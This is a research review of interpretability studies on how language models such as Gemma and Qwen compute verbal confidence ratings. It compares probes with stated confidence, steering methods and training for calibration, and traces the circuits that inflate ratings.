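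The patching experiment used 200 answers that the model had rated highly. As intended, corrupting the answer lowered the ratings to the lowest class, and it changed the first token of the rating in every case. Restoring the line break recovered only about a quarter of the lost confidence.

A quarter is a small recovery if the model stores its confidence at the line break. Kumaran and colleagues reply that they never expected full recovery, because they restored one vector at one layer while the corrupted answer continued to affect every other position. This is reasonable, but patching one position can't distinguish their explanation from the possibility that the line break holds only part of the signal, with the rest elsewhere.

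Ablation, tested on 400 questions at each layer and position, also had a partial effect. Replacing the line break's vector with an average reduced the original rating's lead over the alternatives and changed some ratings, but left many the same.

The swaps give the best evidence that the line break carries confidence and not just the answer's content. Ratings fell when a confident case received the line-break vector from an unconfident one, and rose in the reverse swap. Both changes were larger than those from swaps between cases of equal confidence.

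Gemma seldom gave low ratings, so the evidence for raising confidence comes from at most 221 unconfident cases, which the researchers sampled with repeats to make up 400.

### How the signal reaches the colon

Attention blocking tests the just-in-time hypothesis more directly. When Kumaran and colleagues blocked the colon from attending to the question and the answer, the first token of the rating changed in only about 10% of cases. Blocking the colon's attention to the control token after the line break had an equally small effect.

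They then tried to catch the colon reading from the line break. Since blocking this route had no effect with the long prompt that lists the confidence classes, they used the short one, which asks for a digit from 0 to 9, on 500 questions:

- Blocking the colon from the question and answer again changed about 10% of first tokens, as in the control.
- Blocking the colon from the line break changed up to 21%, with the largest effect at layers 30 to 36.
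- Blocking the line break from the answer changed about 20%, with the largest effect at layers 22 to 28.

Information therefore seems to pass from the answer to the line break, and then from the line break to the colon some six to eight layers later. The effect is modest, however, because the 21% is only about 11 percentage points above the control, and nearly four in five ratings kept the same first token even with the direct route blocked.

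Further tests with the long prompt show how much information about the answer passes through the line break. When the researchers blocked all attention to the answer's last token, 50% of the ratings changed. When they let only the line break attend to that token, 20% changed. For all the answer tokens together, the figures were 70% and 40%. Access from a single position was therefore enough to preserve many of the ratings that would otherwise have changed.

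But 40% is well above the 10% seen in the controls, so other tokens that attend to the answer must matter as well. Some of them may belong to the rating instructions. The model processes those tokens after the request has begun, so an evaluation there would still be a kind of on-request computation, spread over the instructions instead of concentrated at the final colon. Steering had no effect at the two instruction tokens the researchers tried, which counts against this possibility, but there are more than a hundred others.

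Kumaran and colleagues rule out just-in-time computation at the colon with good evidence. They are more cautious about cached retrieval, which they call "the dominant rather than the sole computational pathway" in the settings they studied. Even "dominant" is hard to verify from these numbers, because none of the experiments measures what share of a normal rating comes from the line break.

### Why a model would evaluate an answer unasked

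A model can learn to compute something before anyone asks for it, even though pretraining only rewards it for predicting the next token. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) describes two ways this can happen. In pre-caching, training adjusts the computations at earlier positions to improve predictions of later tokens, which is possible because later positions attend to earlier ones. In circuit sharing, a computation that is useful at one position tends to appear at others, because a transformer uses the same weights at every position.

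They demonstrated both in small models. In one task, the first half of each sequence was random and the second half consisted of the tokens that had appeared most often in the first. During the random half, knowing the most frequent token so far doesn't help predict the next one. Probes could still decode the most frequent token there, but they did much worse when the researchers trained the models with pre-caching and circuit sharing switched off.

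A simpler possibility is that the information is useful immediately and later tokens happen to benefit from it too. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) calls this the "breadcrumbs" hypothesis. Its experiments found little pre-caching in models the size of GPT-2, but more in larger ones. Either explanation could apply to confidence. In ordinary text, what follows an answer often depends on whether the answer was good, since a bad one may be corrected. A model that evaluates answers as they end would be better at predicting what comes next.

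*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) also found that models store information about a passage's sentiment at commas and full stops, which mean nothing in themselves, and that these summaries can affect the output as much as the phrases before them. The line break that ends an answer would be a natural place for a similar summary. These studies make the storage hypothesis less strange, but they deal with toy tasks, board games and sentiment. Nobody seems to have traced how a confidence signal develops during training.

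### What the stored signal contains

Kumaran and colleagues used variance partitioning to test whether the activations at the line break contain more than a summary of the answer's token probabilities. Of their six measures of the answer's log-probabilities, the lowest token log-probability best predicted verbal confidence, explaining 10.1% of the variance. The average explained 8.4% and the highest 2.5%. All six together explained 10.0%, so they mostly contain the same information. Adding the activations at the line break explained a further 38%.

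The log-probabilities came from the earlier run and the ratings from the later one. This did not put the log-probabilities at a disadvantage, since their average explained even less of the variance in the ratings from the earlier run (4.9%).

The 38% figure probably underestimates how much information about the ratings the activations contain. In a separate comparison, a probe at the line break explained about 75% of the variance in the ratings. The difference is probably due to the penalty on large weights. The researchers tuned this penalty in that comparison but fixed it at a low value in the variance partitioning, which made overfitting more likely there.

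The 38% also comes from layer 40. The interventions suggest that most of the information the model needs at the colon has already moved there from the line break by that layer. As in Jiang's experiments, the probe may work best well after the layer where the model uses the information. A figure for layers 21 to 25 would be more informative about the signal that affects the rating.

Verbal confidence contains a good deal of information that log-probabilities lack, yet it was slightly worse at separating right from wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75 for the average log-probability. Kumaran and colleagues interpret the extra information as an evaluation of how well the answer fits the question, but some of it could instead be a tendency to rate certain kinds of question highly. It may also concern what the model will do next, since Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence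 in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that the same post-answer state already encodes whether the model will later commit to its answer or withhold it.

The ratings are only moderately stable. Ratings of the same answers in the two runs had a correlation of 0.63, so one set explains about 40% of the variance in the other. The wording and order of the prompt must account for some of the remaining variance.

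### First-order and second-order confidence

Kumaran and colleagues connect these results to an older debate about confidence in people and animals. Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, set out the main positions mathematically. For example, a person sees a cloud of moving dots and has to decide whether it is drifting left (d = −1) or right (d = 1). The person's brain receives evidence, X_act, which equals d plus random noise with variance σ². If X_act is positive, the person answers "right".

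In a first-order model, confidence uses the same evidence as the decision. If left and right are equally common, then after the answer "right" it is

P(d = 1 | X_act) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2X_act / σ²))

With σ = 1 and X_act = 0.5, confidence is 0.73. Weaker evidence brings confidence closer to 0.5 but never below it, because the person would have answered "left" if the evidence had been negative. This means a first-order system can't conclude that its choice was wrong, however unsure it is.

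People notice their own mistakes, often within moments, so they must have further information. In what Fleming and Daw call a postdecisional model, more evidence arrives after the choice and adds to the original evidence. Suppose a person answers "right" based on evidence of 0.5, then receives evidence of −1.5. The total is −1, and confidence in "right" falls to 0.12.

A second-order model goes further by giving confidence its own variable, X_conf, which is correlated with X_act but not identical to it. Fleming and Daw compare this to one person judging another's decision. The judge has a separate view of the dots and also sees which answer the other person chose. The judge's belief about the direction is then

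P(d | X_conf, a) ∝ P(d | X_conf) · P(a | X_conf, d)

where a is the choice. The last factor makes the choice itself a piece of evidence: if the other person is usually right, the fact that they said "right" makes a rightward drift more likely. Fleming and Daw propose that people evaluate their own decisions in the same way. If X_conf and X_act are perfectly correlated and equally noisy, the second-order model reduces to the first-order one.

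For a language model, the obvious first-order signal is the set of probabilities that determined the answer. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) tested vision-language models on simple visual tasks, such as judging which of two patches has more contrast. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the gap between the logits of the two answers predicted correctness better than the difference in contrast did (an AUROC of 0.91 against 0.86), and it still predicted correctness among images of equal difficulty. The question is whether verbal confidence depends on this kind of signal or on something else.

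*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* favours the second-order account partly because log-probabilities explain so little of the variance in the ratings. This is good evidence that a rating doesn't merely restate the probabilities of the answer's tokens. But all six measures describe the tokens that the model chose, and none includes the gap to the runner-up, which the study of visual tasks measured. A richer first-order signal might have explained more of the variance.

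The other reason comes from experiments at the colon after the word "Answer", the last token before the answer begins. When a model generates an answer, its final vector at this position determines the first token. Kumaran and colleagues reason that if verbal confidence came from the same process that produced the answer, interfering at this colon should change the rating. Steering, patching and ablation there had no effect. A probe at this position explained about 20% of the variance in the ratings, compared with the 75% at the line break.

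This argument is weaker than it looks. The colon comes before "Canberra", so the model's activations there can't contain an evaluation of that answer. Intervening on them should therefore have little effect under any theory in which the rating depends on the answer the model gave. The result does show that the model's state just before it began its answer has no detectable effect on the rating.

### Can the model tell that it was wrong?

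Error detection is a better test, because a purely first-order system, which has only the model's token probabilities, can't do it. Such a system can give low ratings on trivia, where there are many possible answers and even the most probable one can have a low probability. But if the model always picks the most probable token, the system has no basis for preferring a different answer.

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, showed Gemma its own answers to 7,227 trivia questions and asked whether each was correct. Gemma accepted 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. Log-probabilities alone predicted these verdicts with an AUROC of 0.67, and adding verbal confidence raised it to 0.83. Among the wrong answers, log-probabilities barely predicted the verdicts, while a probe at the line break reached 0.96. Whatever leads Gemma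 to reject an answer is therefore largely present at the line break, before the model processes the request to check the answer, and mostly absent from the log-probabilities.

The same study suggests that the line break isn't the only token that stores the signal the model uses to detect errors. The researchers measured error detection with d′, which is 0 when the model can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Corrupting the answer reduced d′ from 1.17 to 0.09, and restoring the line break recovered about 74% of the loss. But ablating the line break alone had no effect. Ablating the last token of the answer reduced d′ severely, and at layer 27 ablating both tokens reduced it further (to 0.31, compared with 0.82 for the answer token alone). The two tokens seem to hold overlapping copies of the signal. The line break is easier to study because it isn't part of the answer, but it may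 not be where most of the error detection happens.

The study also offers evidence on whether the signal only measures question difficulty. The researchers sampled 20 answers per question to estimate how reliably Gemma could recall each answer. They then trained one probe to predict this reliability and another to predict Gemma's verdict on its answer. The two probes' weight vectors were almost perpendicular (a cosine of 0.007), so the researchers conclude that the signals are independent.

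That conclusion needs caution, because probes with very different weights can still detect much the same thing. In the same study, a probe trained on a different task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, had a cosine of only 0.13 with the trivia probe but predicted the trivia verdicts with an AUROC of 0.93. A regression offers better evidence. After accounting for recall reliability, verbal confidence, the verdict and log-probability, the line-break probe still improved predictions of whether Gemma would change its answer, from 0.92 to 0.96.

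These results make a purely first-order account of verbal confidence hard to defend, but they don't show that the model is second-order in Fleming and Daw's full sense. A postdecisional system could also detect its errors by gathering more evidence after the answer is complete. To tell the two apart, a study would have to test whether the model uses its choice of an answer as evidence about that answer, and neither study does this.

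### Other models, tasks and prompts

Kumaran and colleagues repeated the main interventions in several other settings. With Gemma, they tried ratings from 0 to 100, the BigMath mathematics problems (of which the model solved 40%) and the multiple-choice test MMLU (of which it answered 77% correctly). They also ran the trivia experiments on Qwen 2.5 7B and on the 24-billion-parameter reasoning model Magistral Small. In every setting, intervening at the line break affected the rating, but intervening at the token after it did not.

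Steering had a weaker effect in Qwen than in Gemma. Qwen's ratings were concentrated in the middle of the scale, so the researchers had to contrast "Likely" with "Unlikely" instead of using the extremes, which may have produced a weaker steering direction.

On MMLU and in Magistral, vectors from confident cases raised the ratings of unconfident ones, but the reverse swap had less effect. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that this is because both sets of ratings were heavily concentrated at the top of the scale, with Magistral choosing "Almost certain" about 92% of the time. But ratings at the top have room to fall, so a ceiling doesn't explain why vectors from unconfident cases had less effect. A strong default towards "Almost certain" might explain it, since a vector from one position may not be enough to overcome that default.

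In Magistral, ablating the line break had no effect. Confidence information built up over the written reasoning, and the last token of the reasoning held about as much of it as the line break did. In models that reason before answering, which are now common, the line break may hold only one of many copies of this information.

All the attention-blocking results come from Gemma, so the evidence for the route from answer to line break to colon is limited to one model. The researchers also didn't test paraphrased prompts or instructions to answer confidently or hesitantly. Either change might affect the stored signal, or only how the model converts it into a rating.

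The stored evaluation may matter less when the text already contains a confidence rating. In *DualStake*, Xu, Liang and colleagues (2026) had agents search for information over several rounds, stating their confidence after each search and again after the final answer. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct runs that ended in a wrong answer, they replaced the vector at a single token with the average vector from runs that ended in a right answer. Doing this at the last token of the earlier confidence statement raised the expected digit of the final rating by up to 0.36, compared with at most 0.07 at the last token of the answer.

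The final rating in these agents therefore seems to depend more on the previous rating than on the answer being rated. Xu and colleagues didn't patch the token after the answer, where Gemma's signal was easiest to isolate, so an evaluation stored there could still have contributed. But attention can easily retrieve a number already in the text, and a model that has just written one has less need to use other information.

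## Does verbal confidence carry the model's internal estimate of being right?

Gemma's rating depends partly on a signal stored just after its answer, but that doesn't establish how accurate the rating is. The activations might contain much better information about whether "Canberra" is right than the model's rating of 90 does. Researchers test this by training a probe on the activations to predict whether answers are correct, then comparing its predictions with the model's ratings.

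### Probes compared with stated confidence

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) compares stated probabilities with a probe's estimates in an 8-billion-parameter model trained to forecast news events. The model reads a question and some articles, reasons about them, and gives an answer with a probability. Its higher probabilities were too high, since forecasts with a stated probability of about 0.93 were right 70% of the time and those at 0.75 only 44% of the time. The overall expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.093 for the stated probabilities and 0.044 for a probe on layer 21.

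However, the stated probability and the probe separated right forecasts from wrong ones about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.758 and 0.756. The stated probability therefore seems to carry as much information about correctness as the probe's output, but on a distorted scale. The probe's good calibration also depended on its design, since another type of probe separated right from wrong forecasts about as well but was persistently overconfident.

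In other models, the probe does better on both measures. Sarfati and colleagues also tested two general-purpose models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air, and found that probes raised AUROC by about 0.1. Some of the reasoning texts already contained an answer or a probability, which a probe could pick up. When those texts were excluded, the gain was still 0.11 for GLM-4.5-Air, but it fell to 0.055 for GLM-4.7-Flash and was no longer statistically clear.

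In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained probes on two reasoning models' activations at the last token before the final answer. They used TriviaQA for training and tested the probes on that and three other factual benchmarks. The probes' expected calibration error (ECE) was 5 to 38 times lower than that of the models' stated confidence. Part of this advantage comes from comparing a trained predictor with an untrained one. When the researchers rescaled Qwen3-14B's stated confidence to fit its accuracy on TriviaQA, its ECE on that benchmark fell to 0.013, about the same as the probe's 0.015. But the same rescaling left an average ECE of 0.274 on the other benchmarks, where the probe's ECE was between 0.014 and 0.078. Rescaling also can't make the ratings better at ranking right answers above wrong ones, which the probe did better.

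*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* found a real counterpart to the constant rating of 60, which had a perfect ECE but no information. It splits the Brier score into three parts:

Brier = Σ_b (n_b/N)(conf(b) − acc(b))² − Σ_b (n_b/N)(acc(b) − acc)² + acc(1 − acc)

Here acc without a bin is the overall accuracy. The first term measures miscalibration. The second, called resolution, measures how much accuracy differs between bins, so a higher value is better. The third is the same for every signal. On 842 questions put to small Qwen models, verbal confidence (after conversion to probabilities) had an ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.050 for a probe and 0.070 for the agreement among ten sampled answers. But its resolution was only 0.032, compared with 0.052 for the probe and 0.064 for agreement, and it had the worst Brier score. Its ECE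 was low because it stayed close to the average accuracy of 28%.

Small models show the widest gap between ratings and activations. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, gave 524 trivia questions to seven models. On average, 91.7% of their ratings were 95 or higher, and the ratings' AUROC ranged from 0.53 to 0.68. Two models never gave a rating below 50. A later paper by the same researcher, *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, cites this study for the claim that probes reach an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8 on the same questions, but that study included no probes. The later paper's own probes on Gemma 3 4B support the range, scoring between 0.62 and 0.84 across six combinations of layer and position, while the model's stated confidence scored 0.55. Another preprint, *Making LLMs Say What They Know*, reports an AUROC of 0.76 to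 0.88 for probes in seven of eight models, with average stated confidence between about 95 and 99.

| Study | Model and task | ECE, stated | ECE, probe | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarfati and colleagues | 8B forecaster, news events | 0.093 | 0.044 | 0.758 | 0.756 |
| Sarfati and colleagues | GLM-4.7-Flash, news events | 0.287 | 0.054 | 0.669 | 0.768 |
| Sarfati and colleagues | GLM-4.5-Air, news events | 0.255 | 0.102 | 0.691 | 0.783 |
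| Xi and colleagues | Qwen3-14B, EntityQuestions | 0.529 | 0.014 | 0.812 | 0.913 |
| *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* | Gemma 3 4B, trivia | – | – | 0.554 | 0.805 |

*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) found that probes also outperformed stated confidence on mathematics and logic. It tested five open models. After the model had answered, the best probe had a higher AUROC than stated confidence by 0.10 on factual questions, 0.07 on mathematical questions and 0.15 on logical questions.

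These results show that ratings often omit information about correctness that a probe can find, but the ratings may still contain some. In Cacioli's small models, average confidence on a question still correlated at 0.50 with the question's difficulty. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* found that the stated confidence of Llama 3.1 8B matched its uncertainty between answer options better than chance, even before instruction tuning, and that tuning improved the match.

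### Miao and Ungar's two directions

Miao and Ungar offer an explanation for the gap. They argue that a model stores its chance of being right and the confidence it will state in separate places. They tested 7- and 8-billion-parameter models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families on mathematics, general knowledge, trivia and common misconceptions, using three types of prompt:

- The correctness prompt asks the model to solve a problem and doesn't mention confidence.
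- The confidence prompt asks the model to rate, from 0 to 100, how confident it is that it can solve the problem, without solving it.
- The joint prompt asks for the rating first and then the solution.

Miao and Ungar trained one ridge probe on activations from the correctness prompt to predict accuracy, measured as the share of 50 sampled answers that were right. They trained another on activations from the confidence prompt to predict the model's rating. In the base version of Qwen 2.5 7B, the accuracy probe reached an R² of 0.55 on test questions and the confidence probe reached 0.85. The probes' weight vectors were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 at every layer. They conclude that poor verbal calibration is "a readout failure, not a knowledge deficit".

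The activations came from the last token of each prompt, before the model had written anything. The experiment therefore concerns the model's chance of solving a problem, not its evaluation of a finished answer such as "Canberra". The results are compatible with a confidence signal that forms after the answer.

Miao and Ungar also compared two directions made by subtracting averages, one separating high from low confidence and the other high from low accuracy. With the confidence prompt, the cosine between them rose from about zero in the early layers to +0.26 at layer 21. With the joint prompt, it was negative at every layer and reached −0.63 at layer 15. Miao and Ungar call this change the "Reasoning Contamination Effect" and suggest that solving a problem interferes with judging one's chances of solving it.

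Reasoning can't have caused the change directly, because the activations come from the end of the prompt, before the model starts to reason. The difference must come from the wording of the prompt or from the model's preparation for a different task. It is more accurate to say that asking for a solution as well as a rating changes how the two directions relate.

Other evidence on reasoning also fits poorly with their proposal that the model treats the effort of a hard problem as a sign of engagement, which inflates its confidence. In Cacioli's study, a model trained to reason gave lower ratings after longer reasoning, even after controlling for question difficulty. Sarfati and colleagues found that a 32-billion-parameter forecasting model stated nearly the same confidence whether it reasoned first or had to answer immediately, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across questions.

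### Steering the rating to match the probe

If the accuracy signal and the rating are separate, one remedy is to read the signal and adjust the rating to match it. Miao and Ungar do this in two stages. First, they use the accuracy probe to predict the model's chance of solving a problem, and correct the scale of the predictions using a separate set of questions. The second stage has to make the model state a confidence that matches the corrected prediction, so a prediction of 0.40 should lead to a stated confidence of about 40.

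To choose the steering strength α, they try values from −2 to +2 in steps of 0.1 and record the average rating at each. They then use the value whose average matches the rating they want. For example, if they want a rating of 40 on this question and α = −0.6 gives an average of 40, they use −0.6. They steer only while the model responds to the confidence prompt. The model solves the problem in a separate run, because steering had reduced its accuracy when it solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same run.

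On mathematics problems, the procedure reduced ECE from 14.9 to 3.7 percentage points for Llama, from 35.1 to 3.3 for Mistral and from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen. Miao and Ungar describe the improvement as four- to sevenfold, but by these figures it ranges from 3.4-fold to 10.6-fold.

The calibration gains are large, but they provide little evidence about whether the model can use its own accuracy signal, because the probe computes the confidence value and steering makes the model output it. A developer could get much the same calibration by showing users the probe's prediction and ignoring the model's rating. At the largest values of α, steering also adds a vector twice as long as the average activation.

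### Why perpendicular vectors can carry the same signal

Miao and Ungar's explanation relies heavily on the cosine between the two probes' weights. But the study of Gemma's error detection showed that probes with nearly perpendicular weights can still have related outputs, which can happen when the features they use are correlated.

Suppose the activations have only two features, x₁ and x₂, each with variance 1, and the correlation between them is 0.8. An accuracy probe with weights (1, 0) outputs x₁, and a confidence probe with weights (0, 1) outputs x₂. The cosine between the weight vectors is 0, but the outputs have a correlation of 0.8.

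The correlation between two probes' outputs depends on the covariance matrix Σ of the activations, which here has 1s on the diagonal and 0.8 elsewhere:

corr = w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A · w_BᵀΣw_B)

Two probes can also have a strongly negative cosine but uncorrelated outputs. If the confidence probe's weights were (−0.8, 1) instead, its cosine with the accuracy probe would be −0.62, but the formula would give a correlation of exactly 0.

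Subtracting averages gives yet another result. If we select cases where x₁ is high, x₂ will also tend to be high in them, by 0.8 as much. The direction for the first quantity is therefore proportional to (1, 0.8), and the direction for the second to (0.8, 1). The same two signals now give three different answers:

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Cosine between the probes' weights, (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0 |
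| Correlation between the probes' outputs | 0.8 |
| Cosine between the differences in averages, (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1) | 0.98 |

*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) gives a similar explanation for the discrepancy. Average-based and probe directions coincide when the feature of interest is uncorrelated with the others, and can differ otherwise. This is one reason Miao and Ungar could find a cosine of +0.26 between their average-based directions but a cosine near zero between their probes. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the direction representing a feature can be almost perpendicular to the direction a probe uses to read it.

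This problem matters in real models. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes to detect different kinds of true statement and tested each one on the other kinds. The formula above explained 98% of the variation in how well the probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The models' activations had 8,192 dimensions but varied mainly along fewer than 100 of them. In the other dimensions, a probe's weights can be mostly noise, which lowers its cosine with other probes but hardly affects its output. Even two accuracy probes trained on different halves of the same questions might have a low cosine, so their cosine would be a useful baseline for the figure of 0.04.

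Another problem with Miao and Ungar's comparison is that they trained the two probes on different prompts. The model is about to solve a problem at the end of the correctness prompt and about to write a number at the end of the confidence prompt, so it may represent its chance of success differently at these two points. A fairer test would apply both probes to the same activations and correlate their outputs. Kumaran and colleagues trained correctness and confidence probes on the same activations, so their probes would allow this test.

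Miao and Ungar recognise that comparing two single vectors might miss a shared signal. In an appendix, they extract ten directions for accuracy and ten for confidence from matched activations and compare the two sets in four ways. Two of these comparisons have the same weakness as the cosine. In one, they measure the angles between the sets. In the other, they delete the accuracy directions and find that a probe for confidence still keeps 96% to 99% of its R². In the example with two features, deleting x₁ would not change the confidence probe's output, even though the two probes' outputs have a correlation of 0.8.

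Unlike the cosine, the other two comparisons account for correlated features. The strongest correlation between any combination of accuracy directions and any combination of confidence directions was 0.40, and at most layers it was between 0.23 and 0.36. The directions for one quantity explained at most 5.6% of the variance in the other, compared with 64% in the example. Miao and Ungar are therefore probably right that the two signals are largely distinct in these models, but the evidence comes from these two tests rather than the cosine.

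We would also partly expect a weak relationship from the ratings alone, because if a model's ratings predict its accuracy poorly, they can't have much in common with a probe that predicts it well. Little overlap in the activations confirms this mismatch but doesn't explain it. The model might never estimate its accuracy, its estimate might have little influence on the rating, or other components might inflate the rating afterwards.

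The separation may also be weaker in other settings. In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues found that a single direction controls how much a model hedges, and that hedging correlates moderately with how much the model's answers vary in meaning. Sarfati and colleagues removed articles from the 8-billion-parameter forecaster's prompt or added misleading ones. The probe's prediction and the stated probability moved in the same direction in 84% of cases. Both could have responded separately to the changed evidence, but they clearly respond to much of the same information.

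### Why a better probe does not show that the model "knows"

Even if a probe predicts correctness clearly better than the model's rating does, the model may not itself make the estimate that the probe produces. Researchers train the probe on thousands of answers that they have marked right or wrong, and the model has no access to those marks when it gives a rating.

A probe can predict a model's mistakes from its activations even if the model has no internal estimate of being right. Suppose a model often gets the capitals of small island states wrong. To answer such a question at all, it has to represent that the question is about a small island state. A probe trained on answers marked right or wrong can learn that this feature predicts mistakes, and so give those answers low scores. The model itself need not have linked the feature to mistakes.

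Much of what probes detect seems to be about the question rather than the particular answer. Xi and colleagues tested whether their probes could pick out the right answer among several answers to the same question. The probes' AUROC fell to about 0.65 for Qwen and 0.64 for Ministral, no better than checking how often each answer came up. The probes mostly separated questions the model could answer from questions it couldn't.

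*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* compared probes with a classifier that used only the words of the question. Both predicted whether the model's sampled answers would agree, not whether they were right. In 9 of 11 tests on factual questions, the classifier did at least as well as the probe at the first layer where the probe worked. At its best layer, the probe had a higher AUROC than the classifier in all 11 tests, by 0.04 to 0.13. So later layers add some information beyond the question's wording, but much less than the probe's AUROC of 0.78 to 0.94 would suggest by itself.

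A model's activations also carry some information about whether a particular answer is right. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that, early in a model's reasoning, activations add little to a baseline that includes question difficulty when predicting correctness across questions. They can still separate right from wrong attempts at the same question. Comparing attempts at the same question is more useful for judging whether a model evaluates its own answer, because the topic and difficulty are the same.

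A correctness probe may also track something that usually accompanies correctness. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) trained a probe on Qwen 2.5 7B's first answers and applied it again after the user had asked the model to repeat its answer. The model got 80 trivia questions wrong both times, and the probe's score rose on 79 of them, although the answers were no more correct than before. Tran concludes that the score tracks whether an answer persists, not whether it is correct. On four other models, however, the pattern didn't hold for questions left out of the probe's training.

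Miao and Ungar steer only along the confidence direction, and Sarfati and colleagues don't steer at all, so neither study tests whether the model uses the accuracy signal. It may not, because a direction can predict truth very well and still play no part in producing true answers. Ying and colleagues found a direction that separated true from false statements across all their datasets, but steering along it made the model slightly worse at preferring correct answers. Steering along directions specific to one kind of statement did improve its preferences.

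### Training models to give better ratings

If a model has useful information that its confidence rating doesn't reflect, training might teach the model to include it. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* tried this with Gemma 3 4B, under a plan registered before the evaluation. The model answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times, then was trained to state a confidence based on how many of its answers were right, from 5 for none to 95 for all ten. The paper calls this measure self-consistency, but it depends on the answer key, so ten identical wrong answers would give a target of 5.

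The registered plan failed. It kept only the 1,107 questions on which the most common answer was right, to avoid training the model on wrong answers. Nearly all of those had a target of 95, so the model had almost no examples of when to state low confidence. After training, the AUROC of its ratings had fallen from 0.554 to 0.509 and its accuracy on trivia from 57.2% to 49.6%. Under the rules set in advance, these results meant stopping.

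The researcher then ran an unregistered version with all 2,000 questions, and AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model trained on the same targets in shuffled order stayed at chance (0.501), so the improvement came from matching targets to questions, not just from practice at giving ratings. The trained model rated almost every answer either 5 or 95. Of the answers rated 95, 77% were right, compared with 22% of those rated 5. On MMLU, which wasn't in the training data, AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616.

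This result shows that a small model can learn to give informative ratings, but not that it learned to report an estimate it already had. The model might have learned which kinds of question it tends to get wrong, just as a probe can. Training also changed the model's answers, since accuracy on trivia was again about 7.5 points lower than before, and its mistakes may have become easier to recognise.

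Xi and colleagues provide better evidence that ratings can draw on information in the activations. They had Qwen3-14B write out its reasoning, answers and confidence, then replaced each stated confidence with the score from their correctness probe. They trained the base version of the model on the edited texts. On the three benchmarks outside the training data, average ECE fell from 0.542 to 0.113 and AUROC rose from 0.715 to 0.783. Training on the original confidence ratings left ECE at 0.522.

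Xi and colleagues also used the share of sampled answers that were right as the training target, as in the Gemma experiment. This share measured the model's ability on the training questions more accurately than the probe's score did, but training on it worked less well, with an ECE of 0.227 and an AUROC of 0.747. They suggest that the probe's scores are easier to learn because the scores depend only on information in the model's activations, while the measured share also reflects differences between questions that the activations don't contain and the model can only memorise. If this is right, the model can learn to express information from its activations in its ratings, even if it didn't use that information before training.

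Neither the probe nor the retrained model could detect mistakes that the model makes consistently. Xi and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B multiple-choice questions with the options in four different orders. When the model chose the same wrong answer every time, the probe still gave that answer an average score of 0.67. If a model has firmly learned that the capital of Australia is Sydney, its activations may not indicate that the answer is wrong.

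## What inside the model pushes verbal confidence too high?

A model can rate its confidence near the top of the scale even when its activations contain useful information about whether its answer is right. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) searched for the parts of the model that push the rating up. They tested two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on three sets of questions: PopQA (short factual questions, many about obscure people and things), NQOpen (questions people had typed into Google) and MMLU. The model answered each question, then rated its confidence in the answer from 0 to 99.

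### Measuring the preference for high numbers

Like Kumaran and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues measure logits at the rating position, so that they can detect effects too small to change the rating itself. They take the average logit of six high ratings, H = {70, 75, 80, 85, 90, 99}, and subtract the average logit of six low ones, L = {0, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30}:

D = (1/6) Σ_{c in H} z(c) − (1/6) Σ_{c in L} z(c)

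Here z(c) is the logit of the first token of the number c. Qwen splits numbers into single digits, so in that model D compares the digits 7, 8 and 9 with 0, 1, 2 and 3.

Suppose the high numbers have an average logit of 14 and the low numbers 4, so D, the difference between them, is 10. If an intervention lowers every logit by 3, D is still 10 because both averages fall by the same amount. An intervention that only damages the model's ability to produce numbers is therefore less likely to look like a drop in confidence. On PopQA, changes in D had a correlation of 0.82 with changes in the rating itself for Qwen and 0.73 for Llama.

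### Replacing a wrong answer with the true one

To find what raises D, the researchers needed pairs of prompts that differ in the model's confidence but in little else. They took questions the model had answered wrongly and replaced its answer with the true one. For example, when asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, the model answered "architect", which the researchers changed to "politician". The rest of the conversation is identical, and both versions present the answer as the model's own.

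If ratings tracked the truth, the replacement should raise D. It did on some questions, but on others it made little difference or lowered D sharply. Zhao and colleagues kept only the questions with a sharp drop, because opposite effects would cancel out when averaged. The search therefore covers only cases in which the model was much more confident in its own wrong answer than in the right one.

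### Scoring the connections

The search treats the model as a network of components. These are its attention heads and its MLPs (the part of each layer that processes every position separately). An edge connects component a to a later component b if b can read a's output from the residual stream. Qwen has 527,743 edges and Llama has 693,267, too many to patch one at a time, so the researchers estimate each edge's effect:

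score(a→b) = (average gradient of D with respect to b's input) · (a's output with the original answer − a's output with the replacement)

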